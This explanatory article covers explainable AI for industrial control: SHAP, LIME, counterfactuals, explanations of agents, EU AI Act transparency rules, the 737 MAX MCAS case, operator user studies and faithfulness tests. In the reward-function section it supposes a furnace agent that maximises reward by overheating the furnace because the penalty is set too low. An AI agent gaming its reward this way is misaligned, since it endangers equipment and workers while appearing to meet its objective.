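# Explainable AI in safety-critical industry: transparency requirements and the evidence from user studies

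## Explanations of AI systems and the people who act on them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops explanation methods, which produce an account of why an AI system gave an output or took an action. The field exists because engineers build many AI systems by letting a computer adjust thousands or millions of numbers until the outputs fit the data, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the system gave a particular output. This hardly matters for a film recommendation, but in a power station, a chemical plant or a railway, a trained operator supervises the system, is responsible for its safe running, and may have a minute or less to decide whether to follow its advice. Explanations are meant to help with that decision. Whether they do has to be tested, and it depends on several steps each succeeding in turn.

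### A furnace, a model and an agent

A hypothetical steelworks has one electric furnace and two AI systems. The first is a model that uses sensor readings (temperatures at several points, electrical power, the weight of the metal inside, and the flow of cooling water) to predict the furnace's temperature in thirty minutes. The second is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes a sequence of actions. It sets the furnace's power every minute. An operator in the control room watches both systems and can overrule the agent. Metal hotter than 1,630 °C damages the furnace lining, so an alarm sounds whenever the model predicts a temperature above that limit.

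Real plants already work in much this way. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) describes a system at Nanjing Steel in eastern China that predicts furnace conditions from sensor data, with over 90 percent accuracy for the temperature trend. Zhu (2026), in *活力中国调研行丨AI助力炼钢提“智”增“绿”*, reports that the system forecasts two hours ahead, warns staff of anomalies and guides them when they intervene. Bao Gang United Steel in Inner Mongolia has gone further by handing smelting to what Xinhua calls a fully closed-loop system, in which an algorithm replaces manual judgment. Neither article mentions what reasons, if any, operators see for the systems' outputs.

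### The main kinds of explanation

Suppose the model's average prediction is 1,600 °C, and tonight it predicts 1,640 °C. The alarm sounds and the operator wants to know why.

A feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. Here it might give +30 degrees to the high power, +15 to an unusually light load, −5 to a strong flow of cooling water and zero to everything else. These scores add up to 40 degrees, the difference between tonight's prediction and the average. Adding up in this way is the defining feature of SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from the average prediction, as if every reading were unknown, then reveals the readings one by one and records how much each one raises or lowers the prediction. Because that amount can depend on which readings came earlier, SHAP averages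 over all possible orders.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which computes its scores differently. LIME makes many altered copies of tonight's readings, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They describe the model only near tonight's readings, so the same input could matter far less on a night with a full load.

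For images, the usual attribution is a saliency map, which highlights the parts that most affect the output. If a camera filmed the furnace, a map could show that the model relied on the left edge of the melt, but not how the model used that edge. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a dog photograph for which the "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" maps look essentially the same.

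Counterfactual explanations describe the smallest change in the inputs that would have led to a different output, without describing the inside of the model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who proposed them in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. For the furnace, a counterfactual might be that at 11 megawatts instead of 12, the predicted temperature would have stayed below 1,630 °C. This is useful to an operator because she can reduce the power, but a counterfactual about the weight of the load would be no use once the metal is in the furnace. Wachter and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest offering several counterfactuals and considering which variables a person can change.

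An explanation can also show which training records most influenced a prediction. For the furnace model, these would be records of earlier melts. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) identifies such records with a statistical tool that estimates how a prediction would shift if one training record counted slightly more. According to *RelatIF* (2020), the most influential records are often mislabelled or unusual. The paper proposes ranking records by their effect on the one prediction relative to their effect on the model as a whole, which brings up more typical cases. An engineer cleaning the data would find a mislabelled melt useful, but an operator given the same melt as the reason for an alarm could do very little with it.

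Some systems explain their recommendations in written sentences. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a mill that crushes ore between two rolls. A program recommends the pressure and speed of the rolls. The researchers compute SHAP scores for each recommendation and pass them, with background on the machine, to the language model GPT-5, which writes the explanation. In one case the program recommended lowering the pressure by 3 bar. According to the text, the operator's acceptance of a coarser product lowered the recommended pressure by about 3.5 bar, and coarser incoming ore raised it by about 0.5 bar. Because the language model only puts the scores into words, the text can be no more accurate than the scores, and an error in the wording could make it less accurate.

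Finally, engineers can build a model simple enough to read directly. For the furnace, that might be a short list of rules, such as predicting overheating if the power is above 11.5 megawatts and the load is under 80 tonnes. Lundberg and Lee accept that the best explanation of a simple model "is the model itself", but turn to approximations because complex models often predict better. Rudin thinks this trade-off between accuracy and readability is largely a myth where the data consist of meaningful measurements, as sensor readings do. In a project to predict electrical grid failures across New York City, the algorithms her team compared differed by at most 1 percent in performance. One of her objections to explaining a complex model afterwards is that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, since one that always matched the model would be the model. If an explanation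 agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases, the user cannot tell which cases are in the other 10 percent. She concedes that deep learning brings large gains on images. For a given plant, the question is whether a readable model predicts as well on that plant's data, and engineers can test that before they choose an explanation method.

### What an agent is pursuing

Unlike the furnace model, which only makes a prediction, the agent acts again a minute later on a furnace that its last action has changed. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) defines the standard terms. At each step the agent receives a state (here, the readings), chooses an action (a power setting) and gets a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to maximize the expected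 total reward over time, usually in a simulator when the real equipment is expensive.

The agent's goal is therefore whatever the reward function defines, which may differ from what the plant's managers had in mind. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) provide a real reward function in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, where an agent controls the air compressors of a tool factory:

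R = −(energy cost + pressure penalty + switching penalty)

They define the pressure penalty as zero when the pressure is at or below a reference value and increasing above it. The switching penalty applies when a compressor turns on and off more often than its manufacturer allows. Suppose the furnace agent earns reward for each tonne melted and loses some for electricity and for overheating. If the engineers set the overheating penalty too low, the agent may learn to maximize its reward by running the furnace too hot, because that melts more metal.

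A single action rarely reveals a system's goal. A cut in power could be meant to save electricity or protect the lining, and an attribution that gives "temperature" the top score fits both. Goals show more clearly in behaviour over time. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals, chosen to produce visibly different behaviour. For example, one agent collects dots and avoids the ghosts, while another eats first and hunts afterwards.

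Explaining an agent therefore takes more than explaining each output separately. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by what they try to explain: a whole policy, a stretch of behaviour, or one action in one situation. *eXplainable AI for data driven control* (2025) criticises widely used methods for overlooking feedback, the loop in which a controller's actions affect its later inputs. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) warns that even an agent that performs well may run a plant in patterns quite unlike the familiar rules, and that operators may then not accept it, however well it explains each step. The difficulty predates learned agents. In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026) find that operators often cannot see the reason for individual moves by predictive controllers, which calculate the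 best next action from a forecast of the process.

### Reviewing a system and running it

Engineers examine both systems before either is used on the furnace. Robustness analysis tests whether a system still works correctly when its inputs are uncertain. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, give small disturbances of the input as the typical case. For safety analysis, engineers list what could injure people or wreck equipment, work back to the faults and actions that could cause it, and check that something would stop them. A system can be robust but unsafe, such as an agent that consistently overheats the furnace despite noise in its sensors.

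In one such review, Bezold and colleagues held the air pressure at fixed values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar, around the system's upper limit of 8 bar, varied the forecast demand from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity, and checked that the agent's settings made physical sense. They also computed SHAP scores, which ranked pressure as the most important input in the fully trained agent. In a copy trained for only five rounds, the current level of one compressor ranked first, a sign that the copy had not yet learned sensible control. Ribeiro and colleagues had used LIME to find a subtler fault. A classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94 percent of the texts held back for testing, yet it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. In both studies, people who knew the method and had time to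 look at many cases could use the explanations to find faults. Bezold and colleagues still ask for more work on rare and hostile conditions before anyone fully endorses such agents for safety-critical use.

Operators and model developers tend to need different explanations. Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications*, give the example of a pulp mill. Vibration analysts help develop and review the model, and a ranking of the most influential inputs lets them spot any that has too much influence. After the model is released, the mill's operators receive recommended actions, which they accept or reject. An engineer tends to ask how the system arrived at its output, whereas an operator wants to know why it did not recommend what she would have done. A counterfactual explanation answers the operator's question more directly than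 a ranking of inputs.

The operator also has less time. In Darm and colleagues' study of an ore mill, a standard approximation of SHAP took about six minutes to produce stable scores for one recommendation. Their faster method took about eight seconds, which may be just short enough for an operator to wait. The three specialists who commented on the written explanations skipped the detailed breakdown and went straight to the recommendation, so the researchers moved a one-sentence summary to the top. Informal comments from three people are weak evidence, and a formal user study is still to come.

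### From a faithful explanation to a better decision

An operator can safely act on an explanation only if several conditions hold. The explanation must be faithful, meaning that it reflects what drives the model, and stable, so that a one-degree fluctuation in a reading does not produce a different explanation. The operator must understand it and make better decisions with it than without it, accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This improvement must also hold for real operators in real working conditions.

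An explanation can be faithful to a model and still mislead the operator. Suppose a temperature sensor in a furnace roof has drifted and reads 40 degrees too high. The model predicts overheating, the agent proposes cutting the power, and the explanation gives the roof sensor the largest score. The score is faithful because the model does depend on that sensor, but the furnace is not overheating. If the operator takes the score to mean "the roof is hot" rather than "the forecast rests on this reading", she will cut the power and the metal will begin to solidify. Such misreadings are plausible. One of the specialists whom Darm and colleagues consulted had no background in SHAP and could not follow the section on what the SHAP values meant, and the researchers removed the raw values.

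Suppose she reads the score correctly and understands that the forecast rests on one sensor. The screen doesn't show that the sensor is wrong or how to check it, and the system has been right every night this month, so she accepts the cut. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on factory work, describes a similar gap in a system that monitors workers' fatigue. The system's developers used SHAP to identify chest movement and maximum heart rate as the main predictors. A dashboard displays a running fatigue score but gives no instruction that a worker or scheduler could carry out at once.

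Engineering students who see the same screen in a quiet room, with the readings of neighbouring sensors beside it and no time limit, compare the readings and notice the one that doesn't fit. They reject the bad advice more often than students who see no explanation. But an operator on the night shift, with four alarms sounding and twenty seconds to act, never opens the explanation panel.

Success at a late stage also does not show that the earlier stages succeeded. The students may have done better only because an extra panel made them slow down and look at the sensors again. If so, a panel with no information about the model would have helped them just as much.

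## What laws, standards and operators ask of an explanation

Lawmakers, standards bodies and operators all want AI systems that people can understand, but they have different people in mind. An accident investigator can spend months on the records of a failure, while a furnace operator needs to know within a minute whether to cut the power. An explanation that satisfies one may be useless to the other, so anyone testing an explanation first has to decide who needs it and for what.

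### The EU AI Act

The broadest legal requirements come from the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. For the furnace, the provider might be an automation company, and the deployer is the steelworks. Apart from outright bans, the strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components of critical infrastructure and of products as high-risk.

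Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it could become dangerous and the measures that help people oversee it. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that explains its output. Because of that qualification, Article 13 does not require SHAP or any other particular explanation method.

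Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system while it runs. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

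Both articles describe something a person should be able to do, but neither requires the provider to test whether operators can do it. The Act also requires companies to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual", according to the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only to people affected by a decision, such as a rejected loan applicant, and it excludes critical infrastructure.

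The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed them because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A provider that has put a type of system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling new units without meeting the requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Plants often keep control equipment for decades, so some operators may work for years with systems that never have to meet Articles 13 and 14.

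The amendment also means that Articles 13 and 14 will not apply directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the regulation's essential health and safety requirements still apply in the meantime, although it has no harmonised standards on AI. Similarly, the Commission takes the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes civil aviation rules.

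Whether these rules cover the furnace agent depends partly on how the law defines a safety component. The amended definition includes any component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and any whose failure would endanger them. An agent that the steelworks bought only to save electricity could meet the second condition, because it can overheat the furnace. But a safety component in a product is high-risk only if the law also requires an outside body to assess the product, or at least provides for such an assessment.

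Companies usually prove compliance with EU product law by following harmonised standards, because the law presumes that a system that meets these standards also meets the corresponding legal requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have so far published one harmonised standard, on quality management. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard for judging whether deployers can interpret a system's output.

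### International standards and aviation guidance

Other standards already exist, though they are voluntary. One of them, IEEE 7001-2021 from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers the transparency of autonomous systems. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes a draft of the standard, which names five groups interested in transparency: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and the wider public. For each group, the draft sets levels of transparency that assessors can test and that designers can use to assess their own systems. For users, the lower levels call for written information and training material. A middle level calls for a function that briefly explains the system's latest action on request, and the highest level calls for continuous explanations that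 adapt to the user. An assessor can confirm that such a function exists without checking whether anyone understands its explanations.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC treat explainability and safety in separate documents. TS 6254, from 2025, describes what different groups want from explanations and which methods could provide it. TR 5469, from 2024, covers AI in functional safety, the branch of engineering for systems, such as an emergency shutdown, that must work correctly to control a hazard. It sorts AI technologies into three classes by how far existing functional-safety methods can deal with them. Because it is a technical report, it contains guidance but no requirements.

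The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses the operator's situation more directly. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) quotes EASA's definition of explainability, which says a system must be able to give people "understandable and relevant information" about how it reaches its results. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning separates what developers and investigators need from what end users, such as pilots, need during operation. For end users, the applicant has to decide how detailed an explanation should be and when it should appear, given the task, the time pressure and the user's expertise. An applicant can hardly establish from the software alone that information is understandable and relevant, because that depends on the person who receives it.

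### Comprehensibility and traceability

Skraaning and colleagues, writing for a US government programme on extending the life of nuclear plants, name two central principles for safely operating highly automated facilities. Comprehensibility means that operators can understand and predict what the automation does, which they must do to rely on it appropriately. Traceability means that after a failure, the plant's licence holder and the regulator can find out how and why it happened, so that they can prevent a repeat.

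At the steelworks, comprehensibility would mean that the operator can predict that the agent will cut the power when the load is light. Traceability would require the plant to keep the sensor readings, the model version, its output and any explanation the operator saw. Article 12 of the AI Act supports this by requiring high-risk systems to record events automatically. For a learned agent, however, such a log shows what the system did but not why, so investigators would still need an explanation method. The method could be slow and complicated, provided it was faithful.

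Operators cannot wait for a slow explanation method, and how deeply they need to understand the system is a matter of choice. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish three degrees of comprehension. With full comprehension, operators know the inner workings of the automation. With attainable comprehension, they get a simplified rationale for the decisions of an otherwise opaque system. With minimal comprehension, the automation runs invisibly in the background. The researchers expect that future nuclear plants may need attainable comprehension, because the most capable systems have so far been the hardest to understand.

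A SHAP chart or a written explanation offers a furnace operator attainable comprehension. Skraaning and colleagues say part of its purpose is to let operators justify the automation's decisions and build trust in them. That aim is risky in a safety-critical plant because a simplified rationale can make a wrong decision look justified as easily as a right one. Rudin's objection also applies here, since an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere.

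### Seeing into a system and seeing through it

Engineers also use the word "transparent" in two opposite senses. Specialists in human factors, who study how people work with machines, call automation transparent when operators can see its goals, activities, inner workings and limits. In remote control and computer networking, a system is transparent when the user doesn't notice it. Someone steering a robot arm from another room, for instance, should feel as if she were handling the object directly. Skraaning and colleagues call the first sense "seeing-into" transparency and the second "seeing-through". A plant that orders "transparent automation" without specifying the sense could get either a detailed display of the system's reasons or no display.

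The laws and standards above use "transparency" to mean that people can see into a system, but invisible automation is often the better design. Electronic stability control in cars compensates for a loss of grip during braking and steering without informing the driver, and it saves thousands of lives a year. A driver in a skid would gain nothing from an explanation. An operator who receives information about every automatic function may also miss what matters.

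The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when designers hide the wrong function. Its engines were too large to fit under the wings in the same position as on earlier 737s, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This made pilots more likely to raise the nose too steeply during take-off and risk a stall. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like older models, partly because training pilots on a new aircraft is expensive, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the angle was too steep, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

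Pilots had no indication in the cockpit that MCAS was active. Boeing deliberately left it out of the flight crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. Emails between the developers and the US regulator include calls to remove MCAS from the manual and training material, and Boeing's meeting minutes record a warning that presenting it as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". Designers at one point considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure, but it would not have shown when the system was active.

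Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. Each time, a faulty sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose towards the ground, and the pilots struggled against a system they could not see. By some accounts, Boeing told pilots how MCAS worked only after the first crash. If so, the second crew may have known about the system but still could not prevent the crash.

MCAS was not a learned model, and its reason for acting would have fitted on one line of a display. The pilots did not have that line because Boeing presumed that the function would run reliably without them, and better explanation methods would not have changed that decision. Even that line might not have saved them, because they also needed to know that the sensor reading was false, as did the furnace operator with the drifted roof sensor. Investigators later traced both crashes to the sensors,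 so the failures were traceable even though the pilots could not understand the system in flight.

Skraaning and colleagues recommend that designers validate the choice between showing and hiding a function in realistic tests with people. They do not conclude that designers should always show everything, and they speculate that MCAS might have been safe as an invisible function if it had compared several sensors, maintenance had been more dependable and the cockpit had not overloaded the pilots. Their recommendation is the plainest request for evidence from users among the sources of requirements discussed so far, but it comes from a research report and is not binding.

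### What operators say they need

Time limits shape what operators can use. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, compare decisions in power grids, railways and air traffic management, drawing on a workshop with organisations including the French grid operator RTE and Deutsche Bahn. Every decision on the grid has a "last time to decide":

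last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

If an overloaded power line will disconnect itself in 15 minutes, and reducing the output of a power station that feeds it takes 10 minutes, the operator has five minutes to decide. The standard SHAP calculation for Darm and colleagues' ore mill took six minutes, which would be too slow here. The operator also has to know which measures are still available, since some switches need to cool down before she can use them again. A list of the causes of the overload would not include this information.

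Operators in all three industries also weigh conflicting aims. An air traffic supervisor can let more aircraft into a sector, which increases capacity but puts more strain on the controllers and raises the risk of a critical event. These decisions depend on forecasts of weather, demand or repair times, which may be wrong. If an explanation gives only the reasons in favour of a recommendation, the operator has to work out what the recommendation sacrifices and how much it depends on an uncertain forecast.

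Theis and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) studied what an AI "co-controller" for air traffic control would have to explain. They searched the literature rather than surveying controllers, examining 236 articles and reviewing 48 of them closely. As at Faubel and colleagues' pulp mill, developers needed to see inside the model, while end users needed information about its results or behaviour. What end users need also varies with the urgency of the task, their knowledge of the field and how much attention they can spare. The review found that information about a system's limits and possible failures can increase acceptance and trust. But greater acceptance does not ensure appropriate reliance, since an operator who accepts every recommendation will also accept the wrong ones.

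For *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, Mević and Krivić interviewed four engineers at the chip manufacturer Infineon for about 15 minutes each. They asked about virtual metrology, in which a model uses sensor data to predict properties of a product, such as the thickness of a thin film, so that nobody has to measure them. The two engineers who monitored the daily process wanted to know what was wrong and where to look. The two who developed new processes wanted to know how the system arrived at its predictions and how far they could trust it in unusual cases. None asked for attribution scores. The table lists some of their questions and the gaps that Mević and Krivić see in current methods.

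| Question | Who asked it | Why current methods fall short | What might answer it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where should I look for the error? | Process engineers | SHAP scores do not locate a fault or suggest where to intervene | An account of causes that points to a part of the process |
| Is the system working correctly now? | Process engineers | Explanations of single outputs do not monitor the system's health | Defined limits, and alerts when the system needs checking |
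| Did the context change? | Process engineers | Static models ignore maintenance, process changes and new products | Explanations that take these events into account |
| How confident is the prediction? | Development engineers | Most methods do not show uncertainty | Confidence scores, and a sign of whether the data suffice |
| What if I change this parameter? | Development engineers | Feature attributions do not let users explore alternatives | Counterfactuals and tests of sensitivity |

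These questions are concrete enough to design for, but the evidence behind them is limited. Mević and Krivić acknowledge that four people at one company cannot represent an industry. AI played almost no part in the engineers' daily work, so they were mostly describing what they would want from a system they had not yet used. One interview question was "Would you like to know how AI systems make decisions?", to which few people would answer no. The list of questions included no example of a SHAP explanation, so perhaps nobody asked for attribution scores only because nobody thought of them.

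*User perspectives on AI explainability in aerospace manufacturing* (Morandini, Fraboni and colleagues, 2025) used card sorting, a more structured method. Fifteen managers and senior experts at a large aerospace company each received 15 cards naming features of an AI system for planning and scheduling. They sorted the cards by whether each feature would enhance explainability, hinder it or make no difference, then ranked the cards within each group. Help texts, consistent outcomes, and error messages with guidance were most often sorted as enhancing explainability, each by 12 of the 15 participants. Most participants considered technical jargon a hindrance.

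Morandini and colleagues report "transparency of algorithms" as the highest priority, but that ranking comes only from the participants who thought it helped, and eight of the 15 had called it neutral. A designer who relied on the ranking alone might work on exposing the algorithm when more than half of the participants expected no benefit from it. Many of the popular features, such as help texts, would make any software easier to use without explaining a particular decision. One participant said that charts can reduce mental effort, but that ease of use has no bearing on whether a person understands the reason for a decision.

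The participants planned production, which also affects how long a delay they could tolerate. One participant could accept waiting about a minute for an explanation, but a furnace operator with only twenty seconds to respond could not. Neither this study nor the one at Infineon asked shift operators, who have to act while the process is running, so their needs are still largely inferred.

People responsible for a system may need explanations even where the law does not require them. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (Zech, Hammes and colleagues, 2026) states that the AI Act classifies AI for heating and lighting as low-risk. Yet facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort, so they must be able to understand the system's decisions, override them and explain failures to tenants or regulators. If they do not trust the system, they switch it off. Occupants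 need simpler explanations, such as plain-language summaries. These observations come from two research projects and discussions with the people involved, not from a formal study.

### Explanations that operators can act on

According to *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, data scientists can interpret the output of SHAP and LIME, but factory-floor operators can rarely act on it. The dashboard that shows workers a fatigue score without an instruction is one example of this problem. The survey proposes that an explanation should tell a tired worker what to change, for example to lower the bench so she reaches overhead less. It bases this proposal on published research and calls for user studies with operators, safety managers and occupational health specialists to test such formats.

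An instruction is easier to act on than a score, but it can be harder to check. The furnace agent already gives an instruction when it proposes to cut the power. If the explanation panel only adds "reduce to 11 megawatts to prevent overheating", the operator knows what to do but still cannot tell whether the roof sensor has drifted. A more useful message would be, "The forecast depends mainly on the roof sensor, which reads 40 degrees above its neighbours. Check it before cutting the power." SHAP supplies only the attribution for this message. The system also needs the neighbouring readings, a rule for when sensors disagree, and knowledge of what an operator can do about it.

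Practitioners sometimes ask for testing and monitoring rather than an explanation of an output. The Infineon engineers who monitored the daily process wanted regular validation runs and a warning when the system needed checking, but not abstract knowledge of the model. The two who developed new processes did want a basic understanding of the algorithm, but their trust would also depend on the AI running alongside existing procedures for a long period and predicting well under a range of conditions. An operator can learn from a system's record how often it has been right under past conditions, but when a sensor drifts she needs to know what the current forecast is based on, which requires an explanation that describes the model correctly.

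## Whether an explanation describes the model correctly

An operator cannot tell from a chart of scores whether it describes the model correctly. Researchers therefore test explanation methods by computer before showing the results to anyone. They mainly check whether the explanations are faithful to the model and stable under small changes in the input.

Faithfulness is hard to measure because engineers don't already know why the furnace model predicted 1,640 °C, so they have nothing to check the explanation against. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn against confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is agreement with what people expect. An experienced operator expects high power to cause overheating, so a chart with power at the top will look right to her even if the model relies on a roof sensor.

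### Shapley values and two redundant sensors

SHAP takes its scores from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write it as

φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

M is the number of inputs, R is one order in which to reveal them, and S_R is the set of inputs revealed before input i. The function v(S) gives the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The bracket is therefore the change in expected output when input i is revealed, and the rest of the formula averages this change over all M! orders. Lundberg and Lee used results from game theory to show that only one set of additive scores has certain desirable properties, such as adding up to the output. Computing the scores exactly requires v(S) for every combination of inputs. With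 20 sensors there are more than a million combinations, so most software approximates the scores.

For a linear model, which multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight βᵢ and adds the results, the usual version of the formula shrinks to

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the input's average or baseline value. An input's score is its weight times its distance from the baseline.

Suppose two sensors, T1 and T2, sit side by side in the furnace roof, and each measures how many degrees the roof is above its normal temperature. Their readings are always equal in the training data. Model A predicts the rise in the metal's temperature as 2·T1, and model B predicts it as T1 + T2. Both models give the same output on all the training data, so no test of their outputs on that data can tell them apart, but their SHAP scores differ when the baseline is 0.

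| | Model A: 2·T1 | Model B: T1 + T2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction when both sensors read 10 | 20 | 20 |
| SHAP scores for (T1, T2) | (20, 0) | (10, 10) |
| Prediction when T2 fails and reads 0 | 20 | 10 |
| SHAP scores after the failure | (20, 0) | (10, 0) |

Both explanations are faithful, because model A doesn't use T2 and model B uses both sensors equally. The difference has no effect until a sensor fails, but then it can determine whether the alarm sounds. If the roof is 20 degrees above normal and T2 is stuck at 0, model A predicts a rise of 40 degrees, to 1,640 °C, which is above the alarm limit. Model B predicts 1,620 °C, and the alarm doesn't sound. Model A isn't safer in general, since it would predict no rise if T1 were stuck at 0 instead. An engineer who sees the score (20, 0) during a review learns that the forecast depends on a single sensor, which she couldn't learn from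 the model's accuracy on past data.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that real models of different types can also have different SHAP attributions even when their predictions agree.

### Faithful to the model or true of the furnace

The scores in the table depend on how v(S) is calculated when a reading is missing. When only T2 is known, the usual version of SHAP, which Chen and colleagues call interventional, sets T1 to its baseline value, even though the sensors have never disagreed. The observational version instead infers the missing reading from the known one. Since T1 has always matched T2, a reading of 10 on T2 implies 10 on T1, so model A's expected output is already 20 when only T2 is known. Whichever sensor comes first therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives (10, 10) for both models.

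Chen and colleagues describe the interventional version as true to the model and the observational version as true to the data. In one example, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Because body mass index is correlated with some of these inputs, the observational version also gave it importance, even though the model did not use it.

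"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the question. In a test with loan data, the researchers ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced the top ones with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. But in simulated cancer data, where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the observational ranking found more of the 40.

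An operator deciding whether to believe a forecast needs the interventional version. The observational version gives models A and B the same scores, so it doesn't show what will happen if T2 fails. The interventional version runs the model on inputs such as T1 at 10 and T2 at 0. Critics object that such inputs are impossible, but a broken sensor in a plant produces them.

Neither version shows what heats the furnace. Cooling sensor T1 with a jet of air would lower model A's prediction without changing the temperature of the metal. Sarpong and Commey note that most attributions describe associations and support conclusions about causes only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. The operator needs knowledge of the process, as well as the scores, to predict what will happen if she cuts the power.

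### Testing faithfulness without human subjects

The most common faithfulness tests change the inputs and measure how the output changes. *RISE* (2018) introduced two of them for images. A deletion test removes the pixels one group at a time, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and plots the model's confidence in its original answer. If the ranking is right, the curve drops quickly and the area under it is small. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good ranking gives a large area under the curve.

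The same procedure works for sensors. In model A, deleting T1 means setting it to 0, which lowers the prediction from 20 to 0. If an explanation wrongly ranked T2 first, the prediction would still be 20 after the first deletion. If each deletion covers half of the horizontal axis, the area under the curve is 5 for the right ranking and 15 for the wrong one.

A deletion test uses only the order of the scores, so it could not detect that (19, 1) is a bad explanation of model B. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed, also checks their size:

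infidelity = average of (change implied by the scores − actual change in the output)²

The tester chooses the set of changes to average over. If T2 drops from 10 to 0, the scores (19, 1) imply that model B's output will fall by 1, but it falls by 10, so the squared error is 81. The correct scores, (10, 10), give an error of zero.

All these tests depend on what replaces a deleted value. Engineers could replace a temperature reading with zero, the average or a reading from another melt, and a reading of 0 °C inside a hot furnace might disturb the model for reasons unrelated to the sensor's importance. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of replacement strongly affects which explanation method comes out best. The tests are still standard. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) deletes pixels in 100 steps and replaces them with the average colour of the training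 images. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area and repeats the evaluation with different replacements because the results are so sensitive to them. A plant can therefore learn very little from a single faithfulness score unless the supplier also names the replacement.

One way to avoid strange inputs is to delete the top-ranked features from the training data, train a new model and measure how much accuracy it loses. This test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), takes a lot of computation and fails when sensors are redundant. If engineers delete T1 and retrain, the new model learns 2·T2 and is as accurate as before. T1 then appears unimportant, although model A depended on it completely. Because ROAR trains a new model, it measures whether the data contain a substitute for an input rather than whether the model in use relies on that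 input.

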